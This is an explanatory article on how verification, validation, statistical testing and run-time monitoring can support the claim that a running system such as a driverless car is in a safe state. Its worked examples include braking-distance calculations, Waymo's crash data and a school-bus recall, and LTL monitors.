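# Verification and validation evidence that a running system is in a safe state

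## What does it mean to say that a running system is in a safe state?

A running system is in a safe state when it poses no unacceptable risk and some available action can keep the risk acceptable. Engineers make this claim about aircraft in flight, driverless cars in traffic and software agents carrying out tasks on a computer. Operators rely on it to decide whether to keep the system running, and regulators to decide whether to permit operation at all.

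To say that a running system is in a safe state is to make a claim about a particular moment. A car that passed every test last spring may have worn brakes this morning, or new software, or ice on the road ahead, so a good design record alone cannot show that it is safe now. An uneventful trip is also insufficient evidence, because harm can become unavoidable well before anything visibly goes wrong.

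### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from safety engineering, where definitions differ enough to cause trouble. The two sets of definitions that matter most here are those in ISO 26262, an international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, and the University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, the glossary of a research programme on assuring autonomous systems.

*Verification* is checking that a system meets its stated requirements. York defines it as "the evaluation of compliance to a specification", and the ISO 26262 wording reproduced in LHP's *Why is Safety at the Core of Software-Defined Vehicles?* is equivalent. *Validation* is checking that the stated requirements are the right ones for the system's real use and surroundings. York defines it as evaluating whether the specification itself is correct. Suppose a requirement states that a car must stop within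 30 m from a certain speed on dry asphalt. Engineers verify the car by measuring whether it does, and validate the requirement by checking whether 30 m is short enough for the streets the car will use and whether those streets are dry.

York's glossary defines a *hazard* as a condition from which a system can end up in an accident even if only ordinary events follow. ISO 26262 uses a narrower definition, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains: a hazard is a potential source of physical injury to people caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from the design intent. A car that does exactly what its designers intended, in a situation they failed to foresee, therefore presents a hazard under York's definition but not under ISO 26262. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this gap by counting hazardous behaviour of the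 whole vehicle, including behaviour that stems from incomplete requirements or from technical limits such as a sensor's range.

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk is unreasonable if society finds it unacceptable in a given context according to its moral standards. People have to choose this threshold before the engineering starts, because it can't be determined by measuring the car.

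*Safe state* has a narrower technical meaning in the same standard than in everyday use. CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary for automated driving, gives that meaning as the operating mode of an item, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. This covers a car after a failure but not one that is driving normally. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) drops the reference to failure and defines a safe state as any state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. This definition is more useful for a running system, provided one adds that the system can also be kept safe from that point on.

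For some machines the narrow sense is enough. The unmanned road-works vehicle in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) guards a work site from the hard shoulder. Its safe state is a mode named Safe Halt, in which it slows to a standstill and stays there. Having such a state made the project feasible, since a vehicle with more functions has no obvious equivalent for every scenario. Stolte and colleagues recognised that even a *fallback state*, the state designers choose for a system that can no longer operate normally, may carry more risk than people accept.

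A *configuration* is the software and model versions, settings, calibration and operating mode in force at a given moment. The same road-works vehicle, for example, has one mode in which it copies the path of a leading vehicle and ignores lane markings, and another for guarding the hard shoulder. Evidence about how it behaves when guarding the hard shoulder is not evidence about how it behaves when following another vehicle, even at the same speed on the same stretch of road.

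The *operating domain* is the set of conditions, such as place, weather, time of day, traffic and task, for which engineers designed and assessed a system. Traditionally, a human operator kept the system inside this domain, for example by declining to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen point out that without a human at the controls, staying inside the domain becomes part of the safety problem. The system must refuse to start a trip outside its domain, and it must respond acceptably if an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside.

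A *monitor* is a component that observes the running system and outputs a verdict or a warning. A *learned component*, usually a neural network, is one that engineers fit to data instead of writing as rules.

### A car that has hit nothing and cannot stop

Take a car travelling at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. Its brakes slow it by 6 m/s² and take effect 0.5 s after the command. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

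vt + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m.

If a stationary obstacle is 20 m ahead and the car can brake but not steer, a collision is already unavoidable, even though the car has touched nothing and no component has failed. If the brake command goes out immediately, the car still travels 7.5 m before it begins to slow, which leaves 12.5 m for braking. It hits the obstacle about 1.6 seconds after the command, at √(225 − 150), or about 8.7 m/s. Braking could no longer prevent the collision once the gap fell below 26.25 m with the car still at full speed.

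Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give this distinction a precise form. Their *constraint set* contains every state that satisfies the safety constraints at present. For the car, that is every combination of speed and gap in which the gap d is not below zero. A *safe set* is a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves once it is inside, given the way its controller behaves. The largest such set that any permissible controller could achieve is the *viability kernel*, and it corresponds to the *recoverable set*: all the states from which some available action still avoids harm. For the braking car the recoverable set contains the states with

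d ≥ 0.5v + v²/12.

At a speed of 15 m/s and a distance of 20 m, the car is inside the constraint set but outside the recoverable set. It would be inside both sets at 12.7 m/s and the same distance.

Whether a state is safe also depends on the controller. Suppose the software brakes at only 3 m/s², although the hardware can manage 6. The car then needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m to stop from 15 m/s. If the obstacle is 30 m away, the car is still recoverable, since braking at 6 m/s² would stop it in time, but it will crash because its software brakes at only 3. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat safety as a property of the machine and its controller together, and as undefined for the machine alone.

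### Five claims inside one

"This system is in a safe state" bundles together at least five claims:

1. The boundary between safe and unsafe states is in the right place.
2. The configuration in force is the one that engineers assessed.
3. The system's estimate of its own state is accurate.
4. That state lies inside the boundary.
5. An available action can keep it there.

They need different kinds of evidence, and strong evidence for one does nothing to repair a gap in another.

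The boundary depends partly on physics and partly on a judgement about what counts as harm. The 26.25 m stopping distance assumes the brakes deliver 6 m/s². If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car needs about 35.6 m to stop, and a monitor that still uses the dry-road figure will classify a car 30 m from an obstacle as safe even though it can't stop in time. Verification checks whether the monitor computes its formula correctly, while validation checks whether 6 m/s² is accurate for the roads in question. ISO 26262 covers injury to people, whereas UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also covers damage to property and the environment and the injury or death of animals, so two teams using the same equations could still draw different boundaries.

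The configuration is easy to forget because a change in it doesn't show in the car's speed or position. If a software update lengthens the delay from 0.5 s to 0.8 s, the stopping distance grows by 4.5 m and the old boundary is wrong. Koopman and Widen observe that the car industry in practice presumes a vehicle safe once it goes into series production. At best, this presumption covers the version that went into production. The problem is harder for systems that reorganise themselves while running. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes one response, a hazard analysis during development that covers every configuration the system can reach. It also proposes moving part of the safety assurance to run time, when information about the current state of the application is available.

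Even a well-chosen safety boundary can fail if the system's estimate of its state is wrong. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. Its tracking software followed the front half of the bus and disregarded the back half, which the sensors had detected, and the car drove into the back half. Any check of the gap against the stopping distance that relied on the tracked position would have used the distance to the wrong part of the bus. The accuracy of the state estimate may well be the claim with the least settled method of verification. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, written for a working group of the engineering body IEEE, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) concede that it is unclear how to verify that an autonomous system's internal picture matches its surroundings.

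Given the first three claims, the fourth is easy to check with one comparison, which a computer can repeat many times a second. But any error in the earlier steps carries through to that comparison. If the range sensor can be off by 2 m, the threshold should be 28.25 m instead of 26.25 m.

The fifth claim follows from the fourth on paper when the boundary encloses the recoverable set, since every state in that set has a saving action by definition. But this doesn't establish that the action is available today or that anyone will take it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot in an F-16 who lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot could not recover it, but an automatic override rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the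 ground, which showed that the aircraft had been recoverable all the way down.

A monitor by itself does not close this gap. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose brakes no longer slow it as quickly as the requirements demand. A monitor can detect the loss, but it cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier from now on, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous conditions. Someone has to work out the right response in advance and verify that too.

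### Evidence from before operation and evidence from during it

Tests, simulations and mathematical proofs made before a system starts operating can cover many possible runs. The stopping formula, for example, gives an answer for every speed and gap, provided that the deceleration is at least 6 m/s², the delay is at most 0.5 s and the obstacle stays where it is. Larger analyses depend on more conditions. Leahy and colleagues note that for many complex systems, engineers can only prove things about a model of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantees are invalid when the real system departs significantly from its model.

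The operating domain is one such condition, and a large one. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), York's method for building a safety argument, splits the top-level claim into one part about operation inside the defined context and another about everything outside it, from a planned handover to a human operator to an unintended excursion. The guidance covers safety work only up to deployment and leaves later phases to other documents.

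Evidence gathered during operation, by contrast, comes from the actual car on the actual road, so it doesn't depend on guessing which situation will arise. A monitor in the braking car can record that at a given second the gap was 41 m, the speed 15 m/s and the brake pressure normal. But this record covers only one run and doesn't show what the car would have done if a child had stepped out. A log that shows only the absence of collisions is weaker still, because even the car 20 m from its obstacle has no collisions in its log.

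The five claims differ in how much of their evidence can be gathered before the run. Engineers must justify the boundary mostly beforehand, because finding it during the run would mean crossing it. Evidence that the present state lies inside the boundary can only come from the run itself. Engineers analyze the configuration and the saving action beforehand, but the system still needs a check during the run that the assessed version is loaded and that the brakes respond. The state estimate is harder to verify because, although tests can establish how often a sensor errs, a car on the road usually has no independent reference that would reveal a current error.

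Some methods explicitly join the two kinds of evidence. *WAP* (2021), a paper on digital dependability identities, describes *conditional safety certificates*, which safety experts or authorised bodies issue during development after a strict manual check of the safety argument. Each guarantee holds only if the environment meets certain demands, which can't be checked until the system is running. In the braking example, the guarantee would be a stop within 26.25 m, and the demand would be a road surface that allows deceleration of 6 m/s². *Monitors* can serve the same purpose more generally. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reports on a framework in which monitors detect departures from the assumptions engineers made at design time.

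Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach a changing confidence value to the claims in an assurance case, the structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. Confidence rises while the system's safety indicators show no violation and drops promptly when one occurs. They preferred a quick response to danger over exact agreement with the rules of probability, and tested the method in simulation on a driving function for construction zones, whose learned component detects traffic cones. How early confidence drops depends on the indicator. If the indicator were collisions, confidence in the braking car would keep rising until impact, whereas an indicator based on stopping margin would register a violation as soon as the gap fell below 26.25 m.

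## What can testing and proof show before a system is put to work?

Suppose the software in the braking car only has to read the gap and the speed, calculate the stopping distance, and command the brakes before the gap shrinks to that distance. Before the car enters traffic, engineers can read the program, run it, deliberately introduce faults in the components around it, and prove theorems about it. These techniques suit conventional software, which people write as explicit rules. Each can rule out certain failures, but there is a limit to how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate.

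### Reading the program and running it

In a review, people other than the author read the requirements, the design and the code. This is one of the few ways to catch a missing requirement, because a reviewer who knows the roads may ask what the car does on ice. But a clean review shows only that competent people looked and found no further problems.

Static analysis uses a tool to examine the code without running it. The simpler tools search for suspicious patterns and can miss errors. Sound analysers compute a range that is certain to contain every value a variable can take in any run. The stopping formula divides by 2a, so if a comes from an estimate of road friction and the analyser can't exclude zero, it warns of a possible division by zero. If a sound tool gives no warning, no run contains an error of the kind it checks for. But sound tools also raise false alarms, because no algorithm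 can answer such questions exactly for every program.

The method works on real flight software. In 2003 the developers of Astrée, a French analyser, reported proving that the primary flight control program of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors such as overflows or out-of-range array accesses. The proof did not show whether the control laws were right. A braking program that computed stopping distance as v²/a instead of v²/(2a) would pass the same analysis without a warning.

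Requirement-based testing can catch that mistake. Engineers derive test cases and expected results from each requirement (15 m/s should give 26.25 m) and compare the program's output. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercised. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires more coverage as the consequences of failure get worse. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, it requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome of a decision on its own.

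A program might follow the rule "brake if the gap is too short and the car is moving, or if someone presses the emergency button". The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition can change the result by itself. The program should brake when the gap is too short, the car is moving and the button is not pressed. It should not brake if only the gap is made long enough, or if only the car's motion changes and it is stationary. With the car stationary and the gap still too short, pressing the button should make the program brake.

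Code that no requirement-based test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody needs. Coverage is much weaker at revealing code that ought to exist and doesn't. If nobody wrote a branch for wet roads, there is no line for the tests to leave uncovered, and the program can score 100%. (For neural networks, coverage tells engineers less still.)

Fault injection tests what happens when something around the software breaks. Engineers corrupt memory, delay messages or freeze a sensor, then check whether the system detects the fault and responds. Suppose they freeze the range reading at 41 m while the car approaches an obstacle at 15 m/s. The true gap falls to 26.25 m after 14.75/15, or about 0.98 seconds, so the software has less than a second to detect the fault and command the brakes. A pass shows that the system handles this fault at this speed. Passing more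 tests from the engineers' list doesn't show whether the list includes all the faults that matter.

The evidence described so far concerns parts of the system or single reactions. According to University of York's *2.1 System-level verification*, evidence about the behaviour of a whole system comes mostly from tests in the real world or in simulation. Leahy and colleagues recommend simulation particularly where the system's actions could do harm. For example, engineers can simulate a child running into the road ten thousand times, with a different speed and gap each time. The results depend on the simulator as well as the software. If the simulator lets the car brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road when a real car couldn't, passing the tests is not evidence that the car is safe on wet roads. Engineers therefore have to check the simulator against measurements from a real car. Even then, the tests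 cover only a sample of the possible situations.

### Covering every case, in a model

Three techniques cover all cases at once, and they do so by working on a mathematical description.

Model checking explores every state that a finite model can reach and checks a stated property in each. When the property fails, the tool returns the sequence of steps that led to the failure, which engineers can replay. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes a fault that model checking found in the replication design of the DynamoDB database, which could have lost customers' data. The shortest sequence that triggered the fault had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had not found it. Large models can have too many states to check, since 30 on/off variables have about a billion combinations and 60 have about a billion billion. Engineers therefore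 shrink the model, for instance by sorting all speeds into a few classes, and must then show that the smaller model still contains the behaviour they care about.

Theorem proving can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one. For the braking car, the theorem is that if the car commands the brakes while d ≥ vt + v²/(2a), it stops before the obstacle. The car travels at most vt during the delay and at most v²/(2a) while braking, so it travels at most d in total. This proof covers every speed and every gap. It relies on the stopping formula's assumptions about the delay, the deceleration and a stationary obstacle.

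Proving real software correct takes a great deal of work. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) presents a machine-checked proof that the 8,700 lines of C in an operating-system kernel match their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. It assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and some 600 lines of assembly code are correct.

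Reachability analysis suits physical motion under uncertainty. The engineer supplies ranges instead of single values, and the tool computes a region that contains every state the system could reach. Suppose the car's speed is between 14 and 15 m/s, the gap between 32 and 34 m, the delay between 0.3 and 0.5 s, and the deceleration between 5 and 6 m/s². In the worst case, the car needs 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 30 m to stop, which leaves at least 2 m to spare, so no combination within those ranges ends in a collision. For more complicated dynamics, the tool usually can't compute the region exactly, so it computes one that is somewhat too large. It may then report a collision that could never happen, but it won't miss one that the model allows.

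All three results apply to the real machine only as far as the model matches it and its surroundings. The car in the last example can still hit the obstacle on a wet road, even though the analysis contained no mistake.

Tests of compilers give strong evidence that proof removes the errors it addresses. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs to make compilers produce wrong machine code, and they succeeded with every conventional compiler they tried. They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of most of its translation steps, and found no error of this kind in the proved part after about six years of processor time. The faults they did find in CompCert were in the unproved parts and at the edge of the model. For example, CompCert's description of one processor omitted a 16-bit limit on a field in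 certain instructions, so the compiler emitted instructions that cannot be encoded for that processor.

A system's environment can also differ from the one its engineers modelled. On its first flight in June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried an inertial reference system whose software came from Ariane 4. One routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. Engineers had analysed this conversion and left it unprotected because the value could not get that large on Ariane 4's trajectory. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster. The conversion overflowed, the main unit and its identical backup both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory. Leahy and colleagues see a harder version of this problem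 in autonomous systems, since engineers can't model aspects of the environment that they don't know about.

### The limit of a clean test record

Since proof depends on a model, a regulator might prefer to ask how often the whole machine fails. In civil aviation, the conventional target for catastrophic failures is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one per billion hours.

Let λ be a constant failure rate per hour, and suppose that the hours are independent of one another. The probability of seeing no failure in n hours is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for small λ is very nearly e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

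e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand hours of testing without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 per thousand hours. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. A single failure in n hours raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and if engineers change the software to fix the fault, the new program has no test record. Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that test conditions resemble real use and that someone notices every failure.

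Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined apparent ways to demonstrate very low failure rates without impractically long tests. One is to extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs, but this still takes far too much testing. Another is redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Testers could demonstrate the 100,000-hour figure for each program, but they can't assume independence, because programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how rarely the two programs fail together takes as long as the test that redundancy was meant to avoid.

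Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by calculating how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. If a tester starts with almost no knowledge of the failure rate and sees no failures in t hours, the probability that the system will survive another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of 1,000 more is therefore about one half. Confidence in a billion hours requires either a billion hours of testing or strong beliefs held before the test began. They considered other evidence that might justify such beliefs, including good development practice and experience with similar products, and judged that none of it could justify that much confidence.

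Road deaths are much more common than the failures aviation tries to prevent, but showing by testing that they are rare enough still takes too long. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to establish, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone before they offer the cars to the public.

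### Getting more from each mile

The replies accept this arithmetic and dispute its premises: that all test miles are equally informative, and that testers know nothing beforehand.

Most miles of driving are uneventful, so accelerated testing concentrates on the dangerous ones. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in a million miles of normal traffic, and a simulator stages this once every ten miles. Each resulting simulated crash then counts as a hundred-thousandth of a crash in the estimate of the real-world rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) reported speeding up evaluation by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000 with this general approach. This weighting is only as accurate as the data on how often such events happen in real traffic. If the dangerous cut-in actually occurs once in 200,000 miles, the estimate of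 the crashes it causes will be five times too low. The estimate also leaves out crashes caused by any event that nobody put into the simulator.

Scenario-based testing starts from a catalogue of situations. Scanlon and colleagues (2021), working at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona. When they simulated Waymo's software in place of the drivers who had initiated the crashes, it avoided every collision. Although Waymo was testing its own product, the result is informative about the mistakes that kill people now. It is less informative about mistakes that human drivers rarely make but a machine might.

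Engineers can also split a reliability target into smaller ones. Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours, which by the 3/n rule would need 3 million accident-free hours on the road. They object that collecting such data means running unverified systems for a long time. The conventional alternative is to derive reliability targets for the sensors, the actuators and the control system, which engineers can test separately. But engineers must then show that meeting the smaller targets meets the overall one, and any step that multiplies failure rates together is open to Butler and Finelli's objection about independence.

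Conservative Bayesian inference addresses the assumption of ignorance. Bishop and colleagues set out the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), and Zhao and colleagues later applied it to road tests of driverless cars. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which no engineer can honestly supply. The conservative version needs much less information and fills in the rest with the assumptions least favourable to the system.

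In a simple case, the engineers have a prior confidence θ, based on proofs, reviews and earlier tests, that the failure rate is so low as to be practically zero. They want to exclude any rate above p. The least favourable assumption puts all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, just above p, where a bad system is most likely to get through the test undetected. After n miles without a failure, their confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

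θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

To reach 95% confidence for the US road-death rate, engineers who start at θ = 0.9 need about 69 million clean miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. Those who start at 0.5 need 270 million, almost exactly what the classical calculation requires. A sceptic who starts at 0.1 needs about 470 million.

So the method can save a lot of driving, provided that the 90% was justified. It helps much less at the aviation target of 10⁻⁹, where ten thousand clean hours raise a confidence of 90% by less than one part in a million. The claim then rests almost entirely on the evidence that came before the test. The method's main merit there may be exposing this dependence, since θ is a number that a regulator can challenge.

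### What 271 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, 275 million driverless miles was a hypothetical figure. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the company's count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing a serious injury or death, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

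The comparison needs several adjustments, because companies must report even trivial contacts while people often don't report real crashes. Waymo raises the human figures for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are never reported to police. It also weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It doesn't raise the human figures for serious injuries, which if anything makes its own cars look worse by comparison. Other differences remain. For instance, the mileage data don't allow an adjustment for time of day, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

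The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed the reporting problem by reading the reports that companies had filed on highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. Only 22% of the 736 incidents in their final sample possibly met that standard. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

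The IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), very close to Waymo's own 82% even though the periods and methods differ. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars did slightly worse than human drivers, though the sample was small. The IIHS made its own judgements, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes, and no national rule requires companies to publish mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

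Waymo's 271.3 million miles are too few to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, and even a record with no deaths would fall just short of RAND's threshold. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo car was at fault, but the company's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, as the human figures do. If this were the only death in the record, the 95% upper bound would be 4.7 divided by 271.3 million, or about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate of 1.09.

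The national figure is a poor comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures come from city streets. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The large fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely if deaths fall roughly in step with injuries, which is a reasonable but untested assumption.

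### One software release at a time

The 271.3 million miles were also driven by many different versions of the software. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, said Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, a release that stays in service for nine weeks collects some 18 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on that release's death rate would be about 17 per 100 million miles, fifteen times the national rate. Anyone who applies the longer record to the current release is assuming that the changes in between did not make the software less safe.

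NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of a software release that shows how that assumption can fail. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. The release, on 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, the feature could treat a car stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and make the car drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before. Tests of the prediction code alone might well have passed, because the fault lay in how the new code interacted with the old.

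Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. It validated a correction and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, so the episode would not have appeared in its crash statistics.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the correction was adequate. It said most of the incidents identified in its investigation had occurred after 17 November 2025, when every affected car already had the new software. NHTSA has not yet determined why.

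At least one later incident had a different mechanism. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These findings are preliminary, but if they are confirmed, testing the corrected software alone could have missed this failure, because the wrong answer came from a person the car relied on.

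The fix could have lowered the rate of violations per encounter even though the majority of violations came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas the query came almost a year after the correction, and the fleet's mileage had grown in the meantime. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. By the 3/n rule, no violations in 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses would put an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate, provided someone recorded every violation and the software stayed the same throughout. Neither the regulator's notice nor the company's statement gives the number of encounters.

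## How does run-time verification judge a system while it runs?

Run-time verification checks the events or signals of a running system against a precisely stated property. For example, a program on board each Waymo car could count the car's encounters with stopped school buses and check whether the car waited each time until the bus had folded its stop arm. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes the method as a complement to model checking, which explores every state of a model in advance. A run-time monitor follows only the run that is happening, so engineers can use it on software that they can't model or whose code they have never seen.

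### From a rule to a verdict

Run-time verification starts with stating the property exactly, because a program can't check a phrase as vague as "the car brakes in time". For the braking car at 15 m/s, with ten samples a second, a usable rule is that whenever the gap is below 30 m, the brake command must be on in the same sample or the next. The car covers 1.5 m between samples, so in the worst case the command goes out with 27 m left, just over the 26.25 m the car needs to stop.

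Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for rules of this kind. It treats a run as a sequence of states and adds four operators to ordinary logic: □ (always), ◇ (eventually), ○ (in the next state) and U (until). If *short* stands for a gap below 30 m and *brake* for the command being on, the rule is

□(short → (brake ∨ ○brake)).

The school-bus rule needs the "until" operator, U. Once the car has stopped for the bus, it must satisfy *stationary* U *folded*, which means it stays stationary until the bus's stop arm folds. The standard definition of U also requires the arm to fold eventually, so the formula is false if the car waits forever behind a bus with a jammed arm, even though the car is obeying the intended rule. Formulas often differ in small ways like this from the rules people had in mind.

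A tool then turns the formula into a monitor, usually a small machine with a fixed set of states. The monitor for the braking rule has three states and starts in *clear*. A sample with a short gap and no brake command moves it to *waiting*. If the brake command is on in the next sample, the monitor returns to *clear*. If not, it moves to *violated* and stays there. *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) gives a general procedure for generating the smallest possible monitor from an LTL formula. The monitor reaches each verdict as soon as the samples seen so far determine it.

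Next, engineers instrument the system, meaning they make it send the gap and the brake command to the monitor. They can add a few lines to the braking software or read both values from the car's internal network. Added code takes processor time, which can cause a delay in a system with tight deadlines.

Suppose the monitor receives gaps of 31, 29.5 and 28 m, with the brake command off for the first two and on for the third. It moves from *clear* to *waiting* and back to *clear*. The car braked correctly, but the verdict is only "not yet known". If the command had still been off at 28 m, the verdict would have been "violated".

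### What a finite record can settle

An LTL formula describes a run that never ends, but a monitor can observe only the run so far. Bauer and colleagues therefore proposed three verdicts. A property is *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the run so far would satisfy it, *violated* if none would, and *not yet known* otherwise.

Formula progression is a monitoring method that rewrites the formula after each sample into whatever remains to be checked. If the formula is "always p", where p is "the gap is at least 5 m", a sample in which p holds leaves the formula unchanged, so even a million good samples bring the monitor no closer to "satisfied". A single sample without p reduces the formula to "false", and the verdict is permanently "violated". If the formula is "eventually q", where q is "the car has reached its destination", samples without q leave it unchanged, while one sample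 with q reduces it to "true", and the verdict is permanently "satisfied". Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, gave a machine-checked proof that this method produces the three verdicts correctly, provided the monitor recognises every formula that has become trivially true or false.

For some properties, a monitor can never report either a violation or success. Suppose a passenger can press a button to ask a driverless taxi to pull over, and the rule is "every request is eventually granted". If the taxi hasn't pulled over an hour after a request, it may still do so later, so the monitor can't report a violation. If the taxi has granted every request so far, it may fail to grant a later one, so the monitor can't report success. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, call monitoring such a property futile.

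If the rule has a deadline, such as "the taxi pulls over within 60 seconds of every request", the monitor can report a violation as soon as 60 seconds pass without a response. It can confirm that the rule was met only if engineers limit the rule to a single trip and that trip has ended, because otherwise another request may follow. Grosen and colleagues discuss the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults exposed patients to massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its control program was supposed to wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes, and they suggest that monitoring this rule might have saved lives. For that to work, someone would have had to write the rule down, and a violation would have had to stop the beam.

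A property is *monitorable* if observing a run can settle whether it holds, but Amjad and colleagues found several competing versions of this definition. The weakest requires only that at least one finite run leads to a verdict. A stricter version requires that a verdict remain possible whatever has happened so far. Suppose the taxi's rule is "either the car starts in manual mode, or it eventually grants every request". This is monitorable in the weak sense because a manual start settles it at once, but not in the strict sense because no verdict is possible after an automatic start. A property meets the strict definition if a finite run can always refute it when it is false, or if a finite run can always confirm it when it is true. Many other properties don't. Bauer and colleagues reported that 44% of the formulas in their experiments were not monitorable.

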